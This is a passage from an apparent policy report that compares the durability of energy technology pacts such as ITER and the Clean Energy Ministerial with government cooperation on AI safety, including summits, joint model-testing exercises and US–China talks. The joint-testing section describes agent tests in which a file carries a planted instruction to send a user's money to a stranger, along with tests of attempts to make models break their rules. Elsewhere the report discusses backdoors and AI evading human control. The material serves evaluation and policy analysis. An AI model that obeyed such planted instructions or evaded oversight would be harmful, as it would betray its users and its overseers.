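Yu finds that the Partnership did reasonably well on normalisation and badly on the other two. It helped make small climate groups and work with industry more common, and it served as a model for the Bush administration's major-economy meetings, which eventually led to the Ministerial. But it mostly served companies, and even they received too little to depend on it, while the governments that would decide whether it survived gained less.

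The Ministerial served governments directly. For example, its experts helped Nicaragua design a renewable energy policy and advised Mexico on appliance standards. The Ministerial's members choose their own projects, whereas a central committee chose the Partnership's. The Ministerial also never presented itself as a rival to the UN talks.

This explanation is plausible, but there is a simpler one. The Partnership reflected George W. Bush's climate policy, and Barack Obama wanted a UN agreement. Yu accepts that the change of government was important but argues that Obama's administration would not have dropped a body with strong support so easily. That argument is hard to test, because the best sign that governments value a forum is that they keep it. Yu also relies heavily on independent critics to assess the Partnership and on the Ministerial's own publications to assess the Ministerial,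 so the evidence is uneven.

Events since 2019 are somewhat better evidence for Yu's argument. The Ministerial is an American-led forum, but the change of president in 2025 did not end it. The second Trump administration started two workstreams there and did not have to accept Obama's or Biden's climate policy to do so. Keeping the Partnership, by contrast, would have tied Obama to a project that Bush's officials had promoted as better than Kyoto.

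The Partnership also provides evidence on whether technical cooperation weakens emission pledges. Critics called it a distraction from Kyoto, and at the 2007 UN climate conference Japan used arguments similar to those for the Partnership to propose efficiency targets for each industry instead of binding national cuts. Yu concludes that the Partnership did not undermine the case for government action. But governments can use a technology pact as an excuse to avoid emission cuts, and two of the Partnership's founders apparently intended to do so.

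### The IEA's research programmes

The IEA's Technology Collaboration Programmes are much older. According to the IEA's *Technology Collaboration Programme*, the agency set up the scheme in 1975, when its members wanted alternatives to imported oil. Each programme is an independent group of governments, companies and researchers working on one subject, such as bioenergy or fusion. The groups now involve about 300 organisations from some 60 countries, including some outside the IEA.

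Each group arranges its own funding. In the solar heating and cooling programme, representatives of the participating countries and sponsors meet twice a year to approve research tasks, which usually last three to four years, and to allocate national research budgets to them, according to Solarthermalworld (2026). A government can therefore join work that suits its research plans without paying into a large common fund. The programmes also have rules to protect intellectual property, according to an older IEA report.

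One programme, now 50 years old, developed TIMES, a computer model that finds the cheapest way to meet a country's future energy demand. More than 50 countries use it, according to the IEA's *International collaboration continues to power innovation in energy technologies* (2026). Such wide use is stronger evidence of value than a list of workshops, though it doesn't prove that the model improved countries' decisions.

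According to the same commentary, the scheme has had about 80 programmes, of which 38 are still active. It does not explain why the others ended, and some may have finished their work or merged. The scheme has lasted for half a century partly because programmes can close without threatening the rest, much as workstreams "graduate" from the Ministerial. A new programme on critical minerals started in 2026.

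The programmes are also legally separate from the IEA's secretariat, according to an IEA brochure. If the United States carries out its threat to leave the agency, American researchers would not automatically lose their place in the programmes, although their government might stop paying for them to take part.

### ITER: hardware and a treaty

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, as the sun does. In November 2006, China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed a treaty to build it. The EU pays 45.6 percent of the construction cost and the others pay 9.1 percent each, according to the ITER Organization's *ITER Members*.

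Members provide about nine-tenths of their contributions as finished components, systems or buildings, so each government can spend most of its money with companies at home. Those companies gain experience building reactor parts. A member that pays 9.1 percent of the cost also gets access to all the results.

ITER's treaty requires it to publish its scientific results after allowing a reasonable time to protect inventions. In simple models, members drift away from a project when outsiders can use its results, but the treaty makes leaving ITER expensive. The text, in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), barred members from giving notice of withdrawal for the first ten years. It does not let the EU, as host, withdraw at all. Any other member that leaves still owes its full share of the construction cost.

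By February 2026 the United States had completed more than 54 percent of its share of the work on ITER, according to US ITER's *Project Update* (2026). If it left at that point, the ITER treaty would still require it to pay the remaining cost, which a government leaving an ordinary voluntary project would not owe. But the treaty sets no penalty for refusing to pay, and disputes go to consultation, mediation or another procedure the parties agree on.

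ITER was easier to leave before it had a treaty. The United States helped to design it but withdrew in 1998 over its projected cost and management, according to AIP's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003). The EU, Japan and Russia continued without the United States, which returned to the negotiations in 2003. It has stayed since the treaty took effect in October 2007, and all seven members sent representatives to the council in June 2026, according to the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council* (2026). Five months earlier, Trump had ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 other bodies.

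The United Kingdom took part in ITER through Euratom, the European nuclear body that signed the treaty for the EU, and left when it withdrew from Euratom after Brexit. ITER still honours existing contracts with British companies but does not sign new ones.

### Russia and the missing exit

The war in Ukraine has been ITER's hardest political test. In June 2022 the White House said it would wind down research with Russian government institutions, but it had no authority to end Russia's part in ITER, as Ambrose reported for the American Physical Society. Later that year Russia sent France one of the giant ring magnets for ITER's tokamak, a type of reactor that uses magnets to hold the hot fuel in place. Sanctions on Russian ships had delayed the delivery by several months. "Without (the Russian coil), the tokamak will not work," the fusion scientist Leonid Khimchenko told AFP, according to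 *Despite conflict Russia sends France giant magnet for nuclear fusion* (2022).

The ITER treaty has no rule for expelling a member. When members of the European Parliament asked in 2025 how to end ITER's dependence on Russia, EU energy commissioner Dan Jørgensen answered that a country can leave only by its own choice, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. One of the parliamentarians who asked, Teodorescu Måwe, called Russia's membership deeply problematic in *Russia’s involvement in ITER* (2025) but thought that excluding Russia would endanger the whole project.

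CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, did cut its formal ties with Russia. According to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*, CERN and its partners had to cover Russia's planned contributions, and roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave. CERN already had a working accelerator, while ITER was still waiting for Russian parts.

Russia's continued membership in ITER is therefore weak evidence that shared science creates trust between enemies, because the other members had no legal way to remove Russia and could not easily replace its magnet. Still, scientific contact has continued. Russia's science minister visited the site in July 2026, a month after ITER signed a new cooperation agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, a Russian research centre, according to the ITER Organization's *ITER Director-General* (2026).

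### Nineteen years without a plasma

ITER has kept its members but fallen behind schedule. Its 2016 plan was to produce its first plasma, the extremely hot gas in which fusion occurs, in 2025. The plan it presented in 2024 moved the start of research operations to 2035, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*. The news site Mugglehead reports dates of 2034 for the first plasma and 2039 for experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel ITER needs to produce large amounts of fusion power.

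Cracked cooling pipes and badly shaped edges on the reactor's main sections stopped assembly in 2022, causing part of the delay. The expected cost of Europe's share has risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion, according to Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* (2026). Construction has gone better recently. Workers installed the seventh of nine main sections in November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), and had installed the sixth almost six months early.

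The delays are also using up the treaty's 35-year term, which ends in October 2042. The treaty reserves up to five of those years for shutting the reactor down. Unless France agrees to a faster shutdown, experiments would have to stop in 2037, two years before the reactor is due to first use deuterium and tritium.

ITER's members can extend its treaty by up to ten years, but they must decide unanimously by October 2036. Even the longest extension would leave only about 13 years for experiments after a start in 2034, while ITER plans 20. Although the treaty has made it hard for members to leave, Russia, China or the United States could each end the project early by vetoing the extension.

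### The US–China Clean Energy Research Center

Obama and China's president, Hu Jintao, announced the US–China Clean Energy Research Center in November 2009. They planned to raise $150 million over five years from public and private sources, half from each country, with each government funding its own country's researchers. The centre began with clean vehicles, efficient buildings and cleaner coal, and in 2014 the two governments renewed it for a second term from 2016 to 2020. Its most unusual feature was its written plans for intellectual property. Partners kept the technology they brought and agreed in advance how to share rights to anything they invented together. This gave companies in rival countries some protection, though a company could still keep its most valuable ideas out of the centre. The governments did not renew the centre after the second term, but relations between them had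 become much worse by then, so its closure does not show that the property rules failed.

### Six pacts compared

| Pact | Money pooled? | Treaty? | Rivals included | Years alive | Promised result delivered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific Partnership | No | No | US, China | 5 (2006–2011) | Mostly information; many projects unfinished |
| Technology Collaboration Programmes | Varies | No, separate agreements | Varies | 51 so far | Some widely used tools; no overall target |
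| ITER | Partly; about nine-tenths in kind | Yes | US, China, Russia | 19 so far | Not yet |
| US–China Clean Energy Research Center | No | No, a government protocol | US, China | About 11 (2009–2020) | Joint research; no single target |
| Clean Energy Ministerial | Small voluntary fund | No | US, China, Russia | 16 so far | Electric vehicle goal about two years late; others unclear |
| Mission Innovation | No | No | US, China at launch | 11 so far | Missed its doubling goal |

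Neither the presence of rivals nor the amount of money distinguishes the pacts that lasted from those that ended. The Partnership ended and the Ministerial lasted, though both had little money and no treaty. A treaty seems to help with a large machine that takes decades to build, because one government's departure can waste what the others have spent. Exchanging information carries much less of that risk, so the IEA's programmes have managed without a treaty.

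The pacts that ended depended more on a particular political relationship than those that lasted did. Bush's administration started a partnership that Obama's closed, and Obama helped to found the research centre that lapsed under Trump. The Ministerial and the IEA's programmes give governments more ways to change the work without closing the whole body. ITER's purpose is harder to change, and its members stay partly because leaving would cost them so much.

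ITER has the strongest legal commitment but has yet to run its main experiment. The Partnership barely bound its members, yet it passed some of its work to a successor. Three of its eight task forces (38 percent) moved to another body, and about 48 percent of the IEA's programmes are still active. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because a task force that moved in 2011 may have stopped soon afterwards. But they suggest that counting organisations can exaggerate the difference between a pact that closed and one that survived.

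Six cases are too few to establish a rule, particularly when they differ in size, purpose and membership. They are also not independent, because the same governments belong to several of them, the Ministerial inherited projects from the Partnership, and the IEA houses the secretariats of both the Ministerial and Mission Innovation.

They are also among the best-known cases, which makes them a poor sample of energy technology pacts. ITER is famous because it is huge, expensive and late. A small programme would attract much less attention, whether it finished useful work on time or quietly failed. The IEA's *Energy Technology Innovation Partnerships* describes a growing number and variety of such pacts, most of which are rarely mentioned in arguments about whether technical cooperation lasts.

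Researchers would learn more from the 40 or so IEA programmes that no longer exist. They could record who paid for each one, whether it met its goal and why it closed, then compare it with a programme of the same age that is still running. The paired programmes would still differ in other ways, but the sample would at least include forgotten failures.

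## What joint AI safety work between governments has done so far

Governments have worked together on AI safety for only about three years. Even the Asia-Pacific Partnership, the shortest-lived of the energy pacts, lasted five. The political pledges and the technical work both began with the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. Most of the technical bodies came out of that summit and the next one, so pledges and technical work are harder to separate than in energy.

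### Four summits

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union declared that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed, but the declaration set no limits. A smaller group of governments, without China, also agreed with leading companies that public bodies should test new models before release. The UK set up what is now the AI Security Institute to do this testing.

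The second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, produced three promises. A group of governments agreed that their AI safety institutes would work together. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to define, before the next summit, the point at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies by the next summit, stating which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

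Four more companies joined later, making 20. In 2025, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, found that 12 of them had published a policy. None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI) had. Publishing a policy was also the easiest part of the commitment. Each company sets its own risk threshold, much as Mission Innovation's members chose their own baselines, so one company can meet the commitment while accepting risks that another would refuse.

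The ministers did worse than the companies. The declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025 contained no risk thresholds and dealt mostly with wider access to AI, sustainability and jobs. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and the UK declined. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The UK government had nearly the opposite complaint. It said the declaration did not deal sufficiently with national security or explain how global governance would work, so its refusal to sign is poor evidence that it had lost interest in safety.

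All three countries and more than 80 others endorsed the declaration of the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration was voluntary and contained no limits, which probably made it easy to sign.

### A network of ten

The institutes kept their promise within six months, meeting in San Francisco in November 2024 to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. All ten were still members in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), and China has never been a member.

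Members have met about twice a year, usually alongside a large machine learning conference. In December 2025, in San Diego, they renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The name also suited the United States, which had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier, though that may not have been why members changed it.

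The network's founding mission was broader than its new purpose, which is to develop better ways of measuring what AI systems can do. According to the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the institutes were to advance AI safety, help governments and the public understand the risks, and "suggest solutions" to reduce harm. The change made less difference in practice than the name suggests, because the network's main joint work had been about measurement from the start.

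### Three joint tests

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Six roles for models, all unnamed |
| Subject | Mathematics, reading, 14 languages | Safeguards in ten languages, cybersecurity | Agents: fraud, leaks, cybersecurity |
| American part | Joint leader | Input and analysis | Not listed |

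The first exercise used a model from Meta that anyone could download. The three institutes gave it school mathematics problems, reading questions (some unanswerable) and a test in 14 languages. They knew that the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to reveal much about a leading model, but they wanted to find out whether they would all get the same results from testing the same model.

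Singapore's team and the American team at first got different scores on the mathematics problems, 89.9 percent and 96.4 percent, although both had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The teams exchanged code, read through the model's answers together, and traced the gap to how the scoring software extracted the final answer from the text and to the limit on answer length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

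The reading test produced a larger gap that nobody could simply correct. The American team scored the model at 82.7 and the British team at 73.3, because the Americans had spent more time on the instructions they gave it. Working hard on the instructions makes sense for a tester who wants to know the most a model can do, but perhaps not for one who wants to know how it serves ordinary users.

These differences would matter a great deal if governments agreed on a limit. If they restricted any model that scored above 90 percent on a test of dangerous skills, a gap like the one in mathematics would mean that Singapore cleared a model that the United States restricted, and each might suspect the other of bad faith. Countries that pledge to cut emissions can use counting methods that experts have refined since the 1990s, while the AI institutes have only begun to develop their own methods for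 testing models.

The second exercise tested whether a model that follows its safety rules in English also follows them in other languages. Members prepared 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get a model to break its rules. Another AI model graded the answers, and its results looked fairly similar across languages. But fluent speakers who checked the grades disagreed with them in several languages, especially ones with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A government that relied on automatic grading alone could have misjudged how safe a model was for its own citizens.

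Having learned from the first exercise, the members also agreed in advance on how to prompt the model in the cybersecurity tests, which saved time afterwards, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Australia ran some of the tests in Mandarin, so the network examined how models behave in Chinese without a Chinese institute taking part.

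The third exercise tested agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks themselves. In one task, a user asks the agent to post some messages from a file, one of which contains a password. A safe agent leaves it out or asks first. In other tasks, the user openly asks for help with a crime, or a file contains a planted instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

The best pass rate in any language was about 57 percent for one agent and 35 percent for the other, according to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. Models in the earlier conversational tests had reached about 99 percent, but the comparison is rough because the models and questions were different. Under the rules in Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *International Joint Testing Exercise*, an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task outright or, in some tasks, if it could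 not use the tools. The agents therefore did harm in fewer cases than the pass rates suggest.

The sample also had only about 160 distinct tasks, in English. The members translated these into eight other languages, which brought the total to "~1,500 tasks". Kenya wrote ten of the original tasks, on fraud such as phishing and impersonation.

Two AI judges disagreed with human graders on 23 and 28 percent of the results, and in most languages the AI judges were more lenient. In the cybersecurity tests, faults in the test software affected 13 to 40 percent of the tasks the agents failed, so the agents' scores may have been too low. Findings like these are useful mainly to other testers. They are little help in judging whether a particular model is safe, and the institutes warned readers not to use the second exercise for that.

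In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose a test, keep results comparable, get a model's best performance and deal with common faults, all of which had caused trouble in the joint tests. Evaluators could keep using it if the network closed. It is too early to know how many will use it, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that safety non-profits around the world already use the British institute's testing tools.

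### The American institute's new name

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His department's statement called the new centre "pro-innovation, pro-science" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). CAISI stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and became the government's main contact for companies that want their models tested (NIST, 2025).

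CAISI's mission narrowed to "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). CAISI treats Chinese AI mainly as something to investigate, and in September 2025 it published an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

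The United States kept working with its partners after the change. It sent a representative to the network's meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to Australia's Department of Industry. The network's 2026 guidance builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, so American methods still influence the other members' work.

But the United States has done less of the joint testing since the first exercise, which it helped to lead. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, does not list it as a participant in the second exercise, and Singapore credits it only with input and analysis. It does not appear among the participants in the third. The change of president can't fully explain this, because the second exercise came out three weeks after Trump took office and most of the work must have taken place under Biden.

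As in the Clean Energy Ministerial, the United States has remained a member while choosing which activities to join. It can skip a test without leaving, and the other nine members can still run it.

### Who sees a new model first

Unlike the joint tests, the British institute depends on the goodwill of American companies. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. In September 2026 it became clear that the institute also depends on the goodwill of the White House.

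On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

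The Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed its position by 11 October and that companies could again share models with the British institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) took this as a sign that the administration was softening its line on international safety work. Two days later, the UK and Canada renewed their own partnership, agreeing to share information on AI risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

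The network kept all its members through this dispute, even though one had tried to keep new models from another. Its membership count would not have reflected the most serious disruption so far to the British institute's work. The network's own tests were harder for one government to block because they mostly used models that anyone can download. For the same reason, they may not cover the unreleased models that worry governments most.

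### A report, a research agenda and a fund

China takes part in some of the work outside the network. It is among the governments that have nominated experts to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. The report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the evidence on what AI can do and what could go wrong, without recommending policies. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, the first full one in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates between the full editions.

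According to the House of Lords Library, the 2025 edition set out "passive and active" ways people could lose control of AI. In the passive case, people would stop overseeing AI decisions properly, which could happen even if no system resisted them. A shared description of the problem is useful to governments that disagree about what to do next.

The United States did not back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio told Time magazine, although it had supported the previous one. A month earlier, Trump had ordered the country to leave the UN's panel of climate scientists, which does a similar job. The scientists continued their work in both cases. An American withdrawal disrupts this kind of work less than it would disrupt, for example, ITER, which depends on American components.

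The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities from a conference in April 2025. More than 100 people from universities, companies and governments attended, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *International Joint Testing Exercise*. They sorted the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems already in use. Researchers from Chinese universities took part alongside Americans, but they did not commit their governments to anything. The list also has no budget or deadline, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking it.

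The British institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Its partners include Canada's AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The fund began with £15 million and had grown to more than £27 million by February 2026, when it announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries. Neither energy forum has a comparable research fund. Neither China nor the American government takes part in the project, although the two countries have the strongest AI industries. Most of the funded projects are less than a year old, so it is too early to tell whether the money produced research that would not otherwise have existed.

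### What the United States and China have agreed

The most important recent pledges have come from direct talks between the United States and China. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

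Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. The United States had tightened limits on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the meeting, so the talks have not ended the rivalry.

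The two presidents also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement extends a narrower one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A pledge between rivals has survived a change of American president and become broader, unlike the US commitment to the Paris Agreement.

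The pledge may have survived because it is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. It probably requires little change, since few generals in either country would want to hand such decisions to a machine. Neither government can easily check the other's compliance. A pledge by both countries to stop training certain models would be a much harder test.

### The Manchester Compact

The UK wants a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which the UK will chair in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

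- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact is still a proposal. It contains no threshold at which a company would have to stop, although Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" where AI could improve itself without human direction. The British institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month. Those standards may matter more than the four principles, which almost any government could accept without changing its policy.

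The UK has also decided to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is risky because, if the talks fail, the UK will have neither an agreement nor a law, and its institute will still depend on companies' goodwill.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. Unlike the institutes' network, the G20 includes both. But Singapore, which helped lead all three of the network's joint tests, is not a G20 member. The UK would have to bring the network's technical experience to the G20, where several governments have had no part in it. Burnham has offered other countries the British institute's help, which could be a start.

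### What has lasted

The three meanings of "lasting" give different answers for different parts of this record.

| | Body | Commitment | Effect so far | China's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes' network | Still meets | Narrower since 2025 | Shared test methods, one guidance document | None |
| International AI Safety Report | New edition in 2026 | No American backing for that edition | Common summary of the evidence | Nominates experts |
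| Singapore Consensus | Not a standing body | None to keep | List of priorities | Researchers took part |
| Alignment Project | Active in 2026 | Funding has grown | Too early to judge | None |
| AI summits | Four held by February 2026 | Ministers' thresholds missing in Paris | Institutes and the safety report | Signed three of the four main declarations |
| Companies' Seoul promises | Not a standing body | 12 of 20 had published by 2025 | Written safety policies | Three signatories, none of the 12 |
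| US–China talks | Three summits in 2026 | Months old | Too early to judge | One of the two parties |

The summits have lasted as well as the network has, so the technical work has no advantage in longevity. It seems to have a better record of keeping its commitments, but mostly because it promised less. The institutes agreed to cooperate, and they do. The ministers in Seoul made a harder promise, to define when a risk is severe. They faced the same problem that the joint tests exposed, because a threshold means little until testers can agree on a score.

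The joint technical work has had clearer effects than the pledges, because the teams could see their results converge after they compared code. But the pledges deserve some of the credit, since without the Bletchley and Seoul summits there might have been no British institute to run the tests and no network to compare them. The Clean Energy Ministerial likewise began as a companion to the climate talks.

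None of this shows whether technical work outlasts limits on AI, because the leading states have not agreed on any limit comparable to the emission cuts pledged under the Paris Agreement. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the UK and the EU signed it. The treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit what AI systems may do and does not include China.

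Three years is also too short to tell. At the same age, the Asia-Pacific Partnership was still approving projects.

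## Which AI safety research rival states can share and fund

China does not belong to the network of government institutes that test AI models together, so the network's record can't show whether rivals would share safety research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines what countries such as the United States and China could work on together without giving each other dangerous help.

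Governments coordinate when they agree on goals and pursue them separately, and collaborate when they do the work jointly. By these definitions, Mission Innovation's doubling pledge was coordination and ITER is collaboration. A promise to spend more on AI safety would also be coordination. Each country could keep its research at home, which would avoid most of the security problems but make it hard for the others to tell whether it had kept its promise.

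### Why rivals share strategic technology

Rivals sometimes face a danger that neither can manage alone, such as criminals who launder money through cryptocurrency. They may also want to reduce the fear of surprise attack, as the Open Skies Treaty did by letting members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. Or they may want to share the cost of a large project, as with the International Space Station and ITER.

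Occasionally one side gives a technology away. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, with the Soviet Union. Both countries would be safer if neither set off a weapon by accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

AI safety resembles this case more than it resembles energy research. A country benefits if its rival's AI systems stay under control, even if the rival gives it nothing else in return. In the simple model of a research pact, members leave unless they can keep the results from outsiders. But a government that found a way to prevent AI accidents would want outsiders to use it.

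The nuclear record shows a limit to this comparison. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding concluded that sharing more complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Most AI safety methods are probably on the more complex side.

Scientists already cooperate more than their governments do. American and Chinese AI researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, and in 2017 China overtook the UK as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, as Bucknall and colleagues report. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, and politics has made such collaboration riskier. Between 2018 and 2022, under its China Initiative, the US government investigated Chinese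 researchers working in the country. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that other major producers of AI research, such as the UK and Germany, are integrated with the United States but not with China.

### Four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers of joint research. It could speed up dangerous AI everywhere, or help a rival catch up. It could expose secrets outside AI, since studying how AI might attack a country's computer networks requires detailed knowledge of those networks. And a hostile partner could plant a backdoor, a hidden way to get into or deceive a system, in whatever the two sides build. They then ask how far each danger applies to four areas of research.

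| Area | Example | In its favour | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Checks a claim without improving a model | Inspectors learn about chips and security; backdoors |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Writes down what both sides know | States favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | Spreads the cost | The same chips can train harmful systems |
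| Evaluations | Tests of a model's hacking ability | Lets countries use each other's results | Testing methods can also improve a rival's models |

Verification and protocols are the best areas of AI safety research for rival states to work on together. Confirming a company's figure for the computing power it used to train a model teaches nobody how to build a better one. The two sides can also restrict what a check reveals, as the Open Skies Treaty did by allowing only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. Developing the method together also helps, because a government is more likely to trust a measuring device it helped design.

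Protocols carry little danger because they mostly record existing knowledge, but they could still be useful quite soon. Before the United States and China agreed on their channel for AI incidents, they proposed a notification system for incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Such a system won't work well if the two governments disagree about what counts as an incident.

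Evaluations are harder to share because a good tester tries to get the best performance out of a model, and the techniques for doing this can also improve a rival's model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. A precise test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for.

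### Low risk and low value

Bucknall and colleagues compare the dangers of each area and leave the benefits to later research. An area could therefore rank well because work in it achieves very little. This seems most likely for protocols, since a document that only records what everyone already knows may be as shallow as the Clean Energy Ministerial's attendance rules.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) focuses on the benefits and suggests that sharing approaches to testing for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control, would be one of the most valuable results of US–China talks. But Bucknall and colleagues consider these evaluations the most sensitive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes risk evaluations among the areas where rivals have a mutual interest. It cites Bucknall and colleagues for the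 list, although they had rated evaluations as one of the harder areas.

The two positions are compatible if governments share how they organise a test but keep the questions and the best prompting techniques to themselves. They would then share less than the institutes did in their first joint test.

Verification can also expose secrets. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre will see how the operator protects it, and a check that works through the hardware may require knowledge of how the chips work. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or its data. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against backdoors by developing the tools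 in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

These replies are good for narrow claims, such as which model a company ran, but much weaker for the claim people care about most, that a model is safe. Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for mathematically proving an AI system meets a specification are severely underdeveloped and inadequate for language models.

All the institutions behind the 2025 paper are in Western countries, which is a drawback in a study of what rivals would accept. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap, because Chinese and Western researchers wrote it together. It discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and acknowledges that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. The paper is a small example of the cooperation it recommends, though the researchers could not commit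 either government.

### A third of AI research budgets

The closest thing in AI to Mission Innovation's doubling pledge is an October 2023 paper in which leading researchers asked companies and governments to put at least one third of their AI research and development funding into safety and ethical use (Reuters, *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*, 2023).

Chinese and Western scientists proposed the same fraction that month at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In the joint statement attached to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, they called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

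When budgets grow quickly, committing a fixed share of AI research spending to safety is a better target than doubling safety spending. Suppose a company has an AI research budget of 900, with 90 for safety. If it doubles safety spending to 180 while the whole budget doubles to 1,800, safety still gets only 10 percent. A promise to spend one third of the budget on safety would require 600. De Coninck and colleagues made a similar suggestion for energy.

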